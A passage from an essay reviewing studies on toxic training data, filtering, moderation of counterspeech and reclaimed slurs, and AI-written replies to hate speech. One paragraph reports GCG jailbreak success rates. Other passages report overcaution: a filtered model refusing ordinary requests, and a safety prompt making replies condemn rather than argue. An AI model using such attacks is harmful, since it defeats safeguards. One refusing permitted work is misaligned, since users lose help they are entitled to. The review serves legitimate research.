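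Toxicity detection on ToxiGen improved steadily with more 4chan text in the training data, although the models had no fine-tuning for the task and only four worked examples in the prompt. General knowledge hardly changed. In a comparison that held the total amount of text equal, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so all of these models had limited general knowledge.

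The researchers then fitted linear probes to the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier in the text. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Li and colleagues put more weight on the best heads. The 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes, and a researcher steering a model would choose those heads.

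They also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 closest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about 6 for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. But both lists contain ordinary names for groups of people, such as "Gay" in the clean model's list and "Jews" in the 4chan model's. Even the 4chan model's direction, the better of the two, probably mixes up abuse with mentions of the people it targets.

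The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of 30 chosen attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Li and colleagues tried it at three strengths, and also tried simply prompting the models to be respectful. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last column gives language-modelling loss on ordinary web text.

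| Training data | Intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
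| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the 4chan model was more abusive than the clean model, as advocates of cleaning training data would expect. Weak steering reversed the order. The 4chan model's ToxiGen score dropped to 16.3, less than half the clean model's 36.3, and the loss hardly changed.

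Stronger steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.6 but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had before. At the same setting, the clean model's loss rose by only 0.28. This seems to count against the geometric explanation, which predicts fewer side effects in the 4chan model because its toxicity direction is less entangled. However, the same setting may have moved the two models by different amounts.

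Comparing the models at a similar loss is therefore fairer. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering have nearly the same loss, at 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). So at this loss, which model is less toxic depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues fitted their attention-head probes to ToxiGen statements. If they also used those probes to steer, that might explain why the gains are so much larger on ToxiGen.

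Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for this comparison because it had done best under steering, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. With more 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. They describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated and do not recommend it. They expect the best proportion to differ for other models.

Steering is still a specialist technique, so the results for ordinary post-training may matter more. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, showed the same pattern, but the difference was much smaller. On ToxiGen, the clean model scored 39.3 and the model with 4chan text scored 37.6. The DPO result is the study's best evidence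 that toxic text can help a developer make a model less abusive, because the method doesn't require choosing attention heads by hand and fluency barely suffers.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference is 15 prompts and could easily be due to chance.

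All of these toxicity scores come from Perspective API, whose high scores are less reliable after strong detoxification, so there is little reason to trust the exact figures for strong steering. The experiment also doesn't weaken the security argument for removal, because someone who has the 4chan model's weights can switch the steering off and get a model that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4.

### Recognising a subject the model never studied

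Li and colleagues make it plausible that a model needs to read abuse to recognise it well, but an experiment with medical text suggests that this isn't true of every subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether a developer could remove a dangerous ability by removing the relevant text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages after filtering out the medical content.

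They compared three ways of filtering. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. Token removal keeps the page but replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The third leaves the medical tokens visible but doesn't train the model to predict them. Other researchers have applied this idea to toxic text.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Restoring the lost ability by further training took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method.

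Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others, and the probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The gap closed as the models grew. This result counts against the view that a model must know a subject to recognise it.

The filtered models could also learn to refuse, but how well they did so depended on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to decline health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

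Rathi and Radford offer an explanation for why this appears to contradict the findings on toxicity. A model that has never trained on medical tokens can learn to refuse by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It doesn't need to know what a catheter is to recognize that the word is new. Toxic text is different because it mostly consists of words that also occur in harmless text. A model trained on filtered data has seen those words, "just not in the toxic context", so it can't rely on unfamiliarity to recognize toxic text.

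Rathi and Radford tested part of this explanation. If the filtered models only detect that a token is unfamiliar, they should have trouble distinguishing one kind of medical text from another, because all of it is equally new. The researchers fitted probes to separate tokens in neurology papers from tokens in infectious disease papers, and the filtered models did poorly. The result fits their hypothesis, but it is evidence about medicine. A direct test of the claim about toxicity would require applying the same filtering to toxic tokens and repeating the probes.

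The third premise of the argument for keeping the knowledge was that a model must represent toxic text to tell it from similar harmless text. This is too strong as a general rule about recognition, since a model can flag a whole subject because it is unfamiliar. The premise is safer if it covers only distinctions within the unfamiliar material, which is where the filtered medical models failed and where moderators need help. The DynaHate results fit this reading, because the strictest filter hurt performance most on sentences designed to defeat superficial cues, but they don't prove it, since the test sets differ in many other ways.

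Suppose a developer replaced the slur with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the training data. The finished model would probably detect the strange word in all six sentences about the garden tool. But it could not tell from the word alone that the slur insults people from a particular region, so it might treat the rebuttal about the nurses much like the attack on the bus. If the filter had gone by spelling, the sentence about the rusty blade would look suspicious too. An insult made entirely of common words would contain nothing unfamiliar.

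Noticing the strange word would be enough for some purposes. A developer who only wants a chatbot to decline requests for racist jokes might do well with a model that refuses whenever it meets such a word, and judging by the medical evidence, removing the tokens could make that refusal more reliable. But the same model would presumably also refuse to tell a pupil what the word on the locker means.

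It is uncertain how much of this applies to the models that companies now deploy, because none of the models pretrained in these experiments had more than 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed medical ability more effectively as models grew, but that larger filtered models were better at recognising medical text. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it retrieves while answering. That would be a weakness of filtering for dangerous biology, but it could be useful for slurs, because a moderator could supply a definition when the model needed one.

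## Errors from judging the word instead of what is said with it

Moderation systems and data filters can remove harmless posts and training documents because they react to a word and miss how the writer uses it. If a platform deletes the post "He called me a [slur]", it silences a pupil who was complaining about abuse. When a filter drops a page containing the same sentence, probably nobody notices, but the next model has one fewer example of a slur in a sentence that insults no one.

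### Replies that repeat the claim they oppose

Counterspeech is prone to this error because a reply often has to repeat the claim it rejects. In the data that Gligorić and colleagues used, one hateful statement says that Jews are born greedy. The reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes and denies that it has any connection with how Jews actually handle money. The two texts share four words in a row, which is close to the average for all the pairs. None of the paper's examples contains a slur, so the experiment mainly tests how systems treat hateful claims and the names of groups.

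Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. For misinformation, the researchers paired false claims from social media, such as the idea that COVID vaccines alter DNA, with corrections written by other users and recruited participants.

A perfect system would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies. The table gives the hate speech results, scaled to 1,000 replies and 1,000 hateful statements.

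| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT, a small classifier | 244 | 778 |
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 200 | 367 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 111 | 222 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 200 |
| Perspective API, insult score | 44 | 611 |

Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged the fewest replies only because it flagged very little overall. Filtering by its toxicity score would remove one reply in five and leave up more than a third of the hateful statements.

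Perspective's 20% has a margin of error of plus or minus 7.5 percentage points and GPT-4's 8.9% has one of 5, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4, so these rates don't show how much counterspeech a current model would remove.

To test whether confusion between use and mention caused the errors, Gligorić and colleagues separately asked the language models whether the writer of each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged as harmful 15.8% of the replies it had misread this way, compared with 4.5% of the others. Both GPT-3.5 models showed the same pattern. This is a correlation, and a confusingly worded reply might lead a model to make both mistakes without one causing the other.

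Mistaking mentions for uses doesn't explain all the wrongly flagged replies either. Out of 1,000 replies, GPT-4 would misclassify about 220 as uses and flag 35 of them. It would also flag about 35 of the 780 it had correctly classified as mentions, so around half of the wrong flags would not come from this mistake. This is a rough estimate, because the total of 70 is lower than the 89 in the table.

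The error rate also depended on the group being defended. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies to hatred of Jewish people and 9% of those to hatred of people of colour, but only about 1% of those about women or migrants. The experts' replies are harmless whichever group they defend, so the names of some groups seem to have made the model more likely to label a reply hateful.

In the misinformation replies, GPT-4 was apparently more likely to misclassify a polite correction than an angry one. It tended to classify replies correctly when they contained words like "fake" or "lying", while "please" was the word most strongly associated with mistakes.

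Quotation marks, which ought to signal a mention, didn't help. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained them and 10% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people put quotation marks around the worst language to distance themselves from it. The gap was larger for hate speech, at 29% against 7%, but the hate speech rates for quoted replies are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were very few such replies.

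The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt. They defined use and mention, told the model that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and gave worked examples that identified use or mention before labeling the text. They also asked the model to reason step by step. The false positive rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The examples alone lowered it to 5.0%, and the instruction alone to 5.4%.

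The full prompt would save about 73 of every 1,000 replies from removal, but it would leave up about 24 more of every 1,000 hateful statements than before. That is a good trade if a platform has as many replies as hateful statements. If hateful statements are ten times as common, saving the same 73 replies means leaving up about 240 more hateful statements. The researchers also warn that people could disguise abuse as counterspeech to exploit such a rule.

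This prompt gave GPT-4 no information about medieval stereotypes or vaccines. The model presumably already had enough knowledge of them and needed instructions on how to use it.

### Reclaimed slurs

A rule that protects mentions of slurs can't protect reclaimed slurs, because the writer is using the word rather than mentioning it. The clearest evidence that systems judge these posts by the word comes from *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 109 tweets in which non-binary people appeared to use a slur without contempt, then replaced the slur with each of eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting tweets were harmful.

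The annotators judged each sentence twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not. They found 15.5% of the sentences harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second, so most of their verdicts depended on who wrote the sentence.

Dorn and colleagues changed only the slur within each sentence, so they could measure how much the verdicts depended on the choice of slur. That choice explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, but at least 19% for the three language models they tested, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models' share fell when the prompt included whether the author belonged to the targeted group, and fell further when it included worked examples.

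All the systems did worst on posts whose wording shows that the author belongs to the group, for instance by saying "some of us". The best F1 score on these was 0.24. Without extra context, about 19 out of every 20 posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmless. Part of the reason is that hardly any of these posts were harmful, about 15 out of 464 judging by the reported rates. If a system caught all 15 and wrongly flagged only a tenth of the others, about three quarters of the posts it flagged would still be harmless, though that is a much smaller share than GPT-3.5's.

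Chance and colleagues studied whole social media posts instead of sentences with a slur swapped in. They gathered about 12,000 posts and added examples from existing hate speech datasets. From these they chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, favouring posts that an automatic classifier had scored as highly toxic or not toxic at all. They recruited members of the targeted groups through organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and asked them whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech. As in the previous study, annotators answered twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author was an outsider.

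The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author was an outsider. Perspective in effect scored these posts as if outsiders had written them, and it gave every post containing the slur at least 0.40. The pattern didn't hold for the other slurs. For the slur against gay people, the two gaps were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the slur against women, the scores were slightly closer to the judgments that assumed a woman had written the post.

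This collection includes a real example similar to the slur that is spelled like a garden tool. In British slang, a slur against gay people also means a cigarette. Perspective gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty at once, although almost none of the annotators would have reported it.

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test newer systems, with Perspective API included for comparison. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat, and the moderation models were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The audit is from 2026, but all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have only 8 or 9 billion parameters. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the best current models.

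The models' agreement with the annotators' majority label, between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, is easier to judge from the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of posts with matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a system labels half the posts as reclaimed, $p_e$ is 50%. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that labels match on 65% of posts, and a kappa of −0.10 would mean that they match on 45%.

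About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a system that approved everything would get 59% right. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post, got 37% right.

ShieldGemma improved the most. It reads a written policy along with each post, and Chance and Chang amended its hate speech policy to say that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score, which here measures how well it finds reclaimed posts, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But a system that approved every post would score higher:

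$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 1}{0.59 + 1} \approx 0.74$$

A model's F1 score can improve without its judgement improving. The amendment lowered ShieldGemma's average estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform shift that did not improve the model's ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, although the drop for reclaimed posts was about twice as large.

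The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the models were given this instruction only in the prompt with definitions. This put the models at a disadvantage under the basic prompt, and some of the improvement with definitions may come from the one sentence about the author rather than from the definitions.

Some systems may also have flagged reclaimed posts because of their rules. ShieldGemma's original policy lists racial slurs as prohibited content. This explanation fits Llama Guard 3 less well. Its policy forbids content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a greeting between friends doesn't do, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the slurs against Black and gay people at high rates, nearly always as hate.

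Systems also made the opposite mistake. Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the slur against women a hate score close to zero. This slur is common in friendly conversation and even in brand names, and exposure to those uses may cause a system to miss real insults.

The models' explanations hint at what knowledge they lacked. When the models labeled the slur against women as reclaimed, they used words such as "affectionately" and "playful". For the slur against Black people, they wrote vaguely of "communities" and "empowerment", and rarely named the community until the prompt supplied the definitions. Chance and Chang conclude that the models can describe how a slur harms its target much better than how a community uses it. Word counts are weak evidence of what a model knows, but these are consistent with the models' poor results on the slur against Black people.

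### What filters remove along with abuse

A false positive does less harm in filtering training data than in moderating a platform, because the page stays online and the web is so large that a developer can discard millions of harmless documents and still have plenty. An advocate of filtering can reasonably accept many such errors if they are spread evenly, but they do more damage if they remove most of one kind of text.

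In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what the makers of C4 had removed with a list of forbidden words. The list was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than mentions of races or ethnic groups. In a sample of 50 excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled documents, however, did contain material the list was meant to exclude.

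The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary, and found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4 was in African American English. The dialect model learned from tweets, so it may misjudge longer web pages, but only very large errors could explain a gap of that size.

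The 4chan experiment used C4 as its clean data. C4 left out a great deal of abuse, but it also left out many pages on which people discussed slurs, quoted them or used them among friends. Adding 4chan posts restored mostly the abuse. The model became better at detecting hateful statements, but the experiment didn't test whether it could recognise a harmless use of a slur.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven filters to web pages that mention people with Wikidata entries and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Among Western women, the list and the other toxicity filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors,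 so some of the difference comes from text that a developer might have good reason to exclude.

Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.8, removed a much smaller share of the mentions, between 0.11% and 0.13% in every group. A developer can therefore remove only the worst text without much bias of this kind. However, the filters that reduced toxic output most in earlier experiments used far lower thresholds, and this test doesn't show what those would remove.

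The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. Of the sentences flagged by a classifier from the open Dolma project, only 35.8% were also flagged by profanity-check. Two of the most frequent matches for HateBase, a list of racist and sexist terms, were "slave", which appears in any history of slavery, and "married to".

Outsiders can rarely check whether the training data of current models is missing the same kinds of text. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers used to publish their filters more often than they do now. The reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention any filtering for harmful content.

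In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by the filters and 91.3% of that flagged by the guardrails. One sentence they would have kept uses a word for lesbians that many lesbians have reclaimed to describe a film character.

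Those percentages don't mean that nine tenths of everything a filter removes is harmless. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and there were only two annotators. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than judging only whether it was toxic. One of them objected to removing an advertisement for call girls because some sex workers might feel unrepresented, though many developers would remove it without hesitation.

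In the same study, among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These are not shares of all text about either group, because the comparison leaves out sentences that every filter passed. The guardrails also flagged more of the sentences mentioning transgender people. Qwen3Guard, the newest, flagged 68% of them and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. A model could thus be trained on less text about transgender people and then have more of its own sentences about them blocked.

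HateBase had a slight bias in the opposite direction because it lacks slurs against transgender people. This makes it less likely to delete harmless text about them, but also less likely to catch abuse.

### When labels teach the error

Replacing the word list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the classifier learns from people's labels. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of using such labels to make GPT-2 less abusive. They tested methods that change or steer a finished model rather than filter its pretraining data, but one method, training GPT-2 further on comments that people had labelled as non-toxic, comes close to filtering.

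The measure of damage was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the language-modelling loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. All the methods that changed the model's predictions raised its perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended. They also raised it on harmless tweets, and raised it more when those tweets were in African American English or mentioned a minority.

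One detoxification method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method combines GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and the method's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Each tweet in one dialect was paired with a tweet in the other that had the same meaning, so the subject matter can't explain the gap.

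People who compared the models' writing also noticed the difference. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African American English tend to mistake it for rudeness. Because so much abuse targets minorities, the names of those groups also appear disproportionately often in toxic comments. A model trained on the comments left after filtering learns to avoid the dialect and the names along with the abuse.

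This helps explain why GPT-4 could flag a defence of Jewish people, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what labels it learned from. It also suggests better labels as a remedy, which would not require keeping more toxic text. A classifier would learn fewer mistakes if annotators recognised the dialect and had instructions on how to treat quotations.

### Knowing a slur's harmless uses

The language models in these tests were almost certainly trained on text containing slurs, yet they still confused insults with other uses of the same words. Leaving slurs in the training data is therefore not enough to make a model good at detecting abuse. The model must also learn how people quote, discuss and reclaim slurs.

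That changes which text is worth keeping. A model can learn that a slur is an insult from a handful of forum posts that use it as one, so thousands more would add little. Court reports, novels and conversations within the targeted group would teach it more about the cases that moderators find difficult. Filtering with a word list removes all of this text. A toxicity classifier may keep some of the court reports, but if it resembles the systems in the audit, it will discard much of the friendly conversation.

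None of these studies changed the amount of harmless text containing slurs in a model's training data and then measured the effect on moderation, so they can't show that adding such text would fix the errors. Some errors would remain in any case, because a short post often doesn't reveal who wrote it, and even members of the targeted groups disagree about what the post means.

The results also give some support for removing the knowledge. If a model's judgements about reclaimed slurs are barely better than chance, removing what it knows about them would reduce its accuracy on that task only slightly. The case for removal is weaker for counterspeech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the replies to hate speech once the prompt explained the distinction, and a model that had never learned what the hateful claims meant might not have been able to follow the explanation.

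## Writing counterspeech and answering questions about offensive language

To write a reply to hate speech, a model has to identify what the hateful post claims and argue against it, which is harder than moderating a reply, where it only has to decide whether the reply is itself hateful. People also ask chatbots what a slur means, how to translate one, or what to do after somebody has called them one. The knowledge of the word needed to answer these requests ranges from almost none to detailed.

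### From a coded post to a reply

bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a study from a German research institute, divides the work into detecting hate speech, deciding whether and how to respond, writing the response and dealing with the aftermath. Coded language makes all of this harder. Suppose someone posts in a residents' group: "A family of Mondays has bought number 12. There goes the street." "Monday" here is the code for the N-word that Hom describes.

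Someone replying to the post must first recognise that it is hostile, which "There goes the street" makes clear to almost anyone. They must then identify the target, which requires knowing that "Monday" is code for a Black person. Without that knowledge, they might assume that Monday is the family's surname. Knowing the code also lets them infer the post's unstated claim that Black neighbours make a street worse.

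Real posts also leave claims unstated. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, studied 227 posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, after breaking each one into premises and a conclusion. In 15 posts, annotators found no part hateful when read on its own. One complains that an Irish prison is like a luxury hotel and that "they", whom the post never identifies, may flee the country before they see it. The annotators also had trouble understanding some posts that used the forum's own vocabulary and referred to conspiracy theories without explaining them.

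The writer of counterspeech must then choose a strategy. A factual reply requires the most knowledge, because the writer has to know both the stereotype and the evidence against it. The facts must also bear on the claim. In an example from Bonaldi and colleagues, someone posts that they wish slavery were legal again, and someone else replies by describing when and how the United States abolished it. The reply is accurate but doesn't explain why slavery was wrong.

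An appeal to empathy requires knowing who has been insulted but not much about the stereotype, and a question may require neither. In one post from the data that Gligorić and colleagues used, the writer complains that schools force-feed children Islam. Someone replies by asking what the writer means and adds, "I haven't seen anything like this." Similarly, a neighbour who had never heard of the code could ask what is wrong with the people at number 12.

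A reply that uses knowledge of the code might read: "You're using 'Monday' to insult Black people. This family has bought a house, as you did. What have they done wrong?" This exposes the code without spelling out the slur and opposes the claim without restating it. But it also teaches the code to neighbours who didn't know it. If the family really is called Monday, the reply accuses the poster of something he may not have meant, so a careful writer would first ask him what he meant.

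### Safety instructions and weak arguments

Bonaldi and colleagues studied whether safety measures make a model's counterspeech less convincing. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small open model that apparently had no safety training. When they gave it 113 unsafe prompts, including requests for jokes about minorities, it gave unsafe answers to 64. Its successor, v0.2, gave unsafe answers to 20.

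Because the older model had so few safeguards of its own, the researchers could add them through a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. They instructed the model, among other things, to "avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and kept everything else the same.

The model wrote replies of up to two sentences. It was prompted to attack either the whole post or one part of it (the hateful part, the weakest part or the implied claim). Annotators had already checked and corrected these parts. Seventeen volunteers then rated 285 post-reply pairs. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 to 5, for cogency, meaning the number and soundness of the arguments in the reply.

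| What the reply attacks | With safety prompt | Without safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The whole post | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| The hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| The weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| The implied claim | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| All replies | 3.04 | 3.38 |

The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The volunteers found the two sets of replies about equally polite and free of hate, so the safety prompt made the replies somewhat less cogent and little safer. With the prompt, the model tended to condemn a post instead of answering it. When one post implied that Black people were uncivilised, the model called the statement harmful and unethical and urged readers to create a more just society. Without the prompt, it answered that civilisation depends on culture, reason and cooperation rather than physical abilities.

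The safety prompt changed how the model used its knowledge but can't have removed any of it, because the model's weights were the same in both conditions. This result therefore isn't evidence about what the model knew.

The row for the implied claim is more relevant to knowledge. With the safety prompt, stating that claim in the prompt raised cogency by half a point compared with attacking the whole post, but it made little difference without the safety prompt. Perhaps the model could already identify what the posts implied when it had no safety prompt. However, each combination received only about 36 ratings on average, and most of the posts were openly hateful, so the experiment is weak evidence about coded ones.

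In newer studies, replies with better arguments don't seem to be less safe. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), three native speakers per language rated replies that the model Ministral wrote to 25 hateful messages under four prompting strategies. In English, average cogency ranged from 2.79 to 4.57 depending on the strategy, while safety stayed between 4.56 and 4.65. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) describes a system that uses the category of hate when writing a reply. Thirty annotators preferred its replies to those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

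More information doesn't always improve a reply, though. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) compared 36 configurations of a Llama 2 model that answered toxic comments in political discussions on Reddit. Some configurations gave the model earlier messages from the conversation, the user's ten previous posts, or a summary of the user's style and interests. In a preregistered survey, simple prompts that combined the conversation with the user's history made replies seem more suitable and persuasive, but several other kinds of tailoring made them worse.

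### Whether replies change what people post

A reply that annotators find convincing may still have no effect on the person who receives it. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) tested the effect on recipients by replying to xenophobic tweets. They found that users deleted more of their tweets after receiving replies that described the experiences of the people they had attacked.

Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, including Hangartner, followed this up with an experiment on 2,102 racist or xenophobic tweets from users in the United States (*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, 2025). The researchers left a control group of tweets unanswered and replied to the others within a day, from accounts with invented identities. Some replies only expressed disapproval. Others asked the sender to imagine the target's point of view, compared the attack with the sender's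 own experiences of being attacked online, or relayed what members of the minority go through. The table groups the last three kinds as "perspective" replies and covers the following four weeks.

| Reply | Senders who deleted the tweet | Xenophobic share of later tweets | Likes per tweet | Retweets per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.6% | 1.98 | 0.28 |
| Disapproval | 6.6% | 0.3% | 1.50 | 0.10 |
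| Perspective | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The increase in deletions after perspective replies is the only solid result here (p = 0.003, or 0.012 after correcting for multiple tests). It amounts to about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The fall in likes is not statistically significant after the correction, and part of it follows from the deletions, because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes. The later share of xenophobic tweets halved, but it was already so low that the difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore can't show whether senders changed their habits or just removed one embarrassing tweet. Of the senders' 418 answers, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account.

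Machine-written replies did worse in a similar experiment. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, randomly divided 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content into five groups. One group received no reply. Two received prewritten messages, one appealing to empathy and the other warning that such posts could damage the writer's reputation. For the last two groups, Llama 3 70B wrote replies with the same two aims, tailored to each post. Over two weeks, the prewritten warnings significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have increased the toxicity of users' posts.

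This complicates the claim that good counterspeech requires rich knowledge of stereotypes. Sending a prewritten warning requires knowing that a post is hateful, but not why. The researchers identified the hateful posts themselves by searching for a list of hateful keywords and checking the results by hand. The post about number 12 would not have received a warning if "Monday" had not been on the list. The result supports keeping such knowledge for detecting hateful posts more than for writing replies.

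Knowing the facts may not help either. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, describes an experiment by Carthy and Sarma (2021) in which correcting false information in hate speech made participants more inclined to see violence as legitimate. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and found that replies stating an opinion plainly and without insults were followed by the least hate, even if they contained no facts. That study is observational, so calmer discussions may have attracted calmer replies, although the researchers used matching to reduce this problem.

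The effect of counterspeech can depend on who replies as well as what they write. *Behind the Counter* (2024) describes an experiment in which people used fewer racist slurs after a bot posing as a high-status white man replied to them. It also cites Miškolci and colleagues (2018), who doubt that counterspeech deters people from posting hate at all.

The evidence about tailored replies is limited. Bär and colleagues tested single replies from a model that is now far behind newer ones, which might do better. Both field experiments also focused on the senders and on people who liked or shared their posts. Neither measured how replies affect the people a post insults, such as the family at number 12, who might also read the thread. It could matter to them that a neighbour understood the insult and objected, whether or not the poster deleted it.

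### When a general answer is enough

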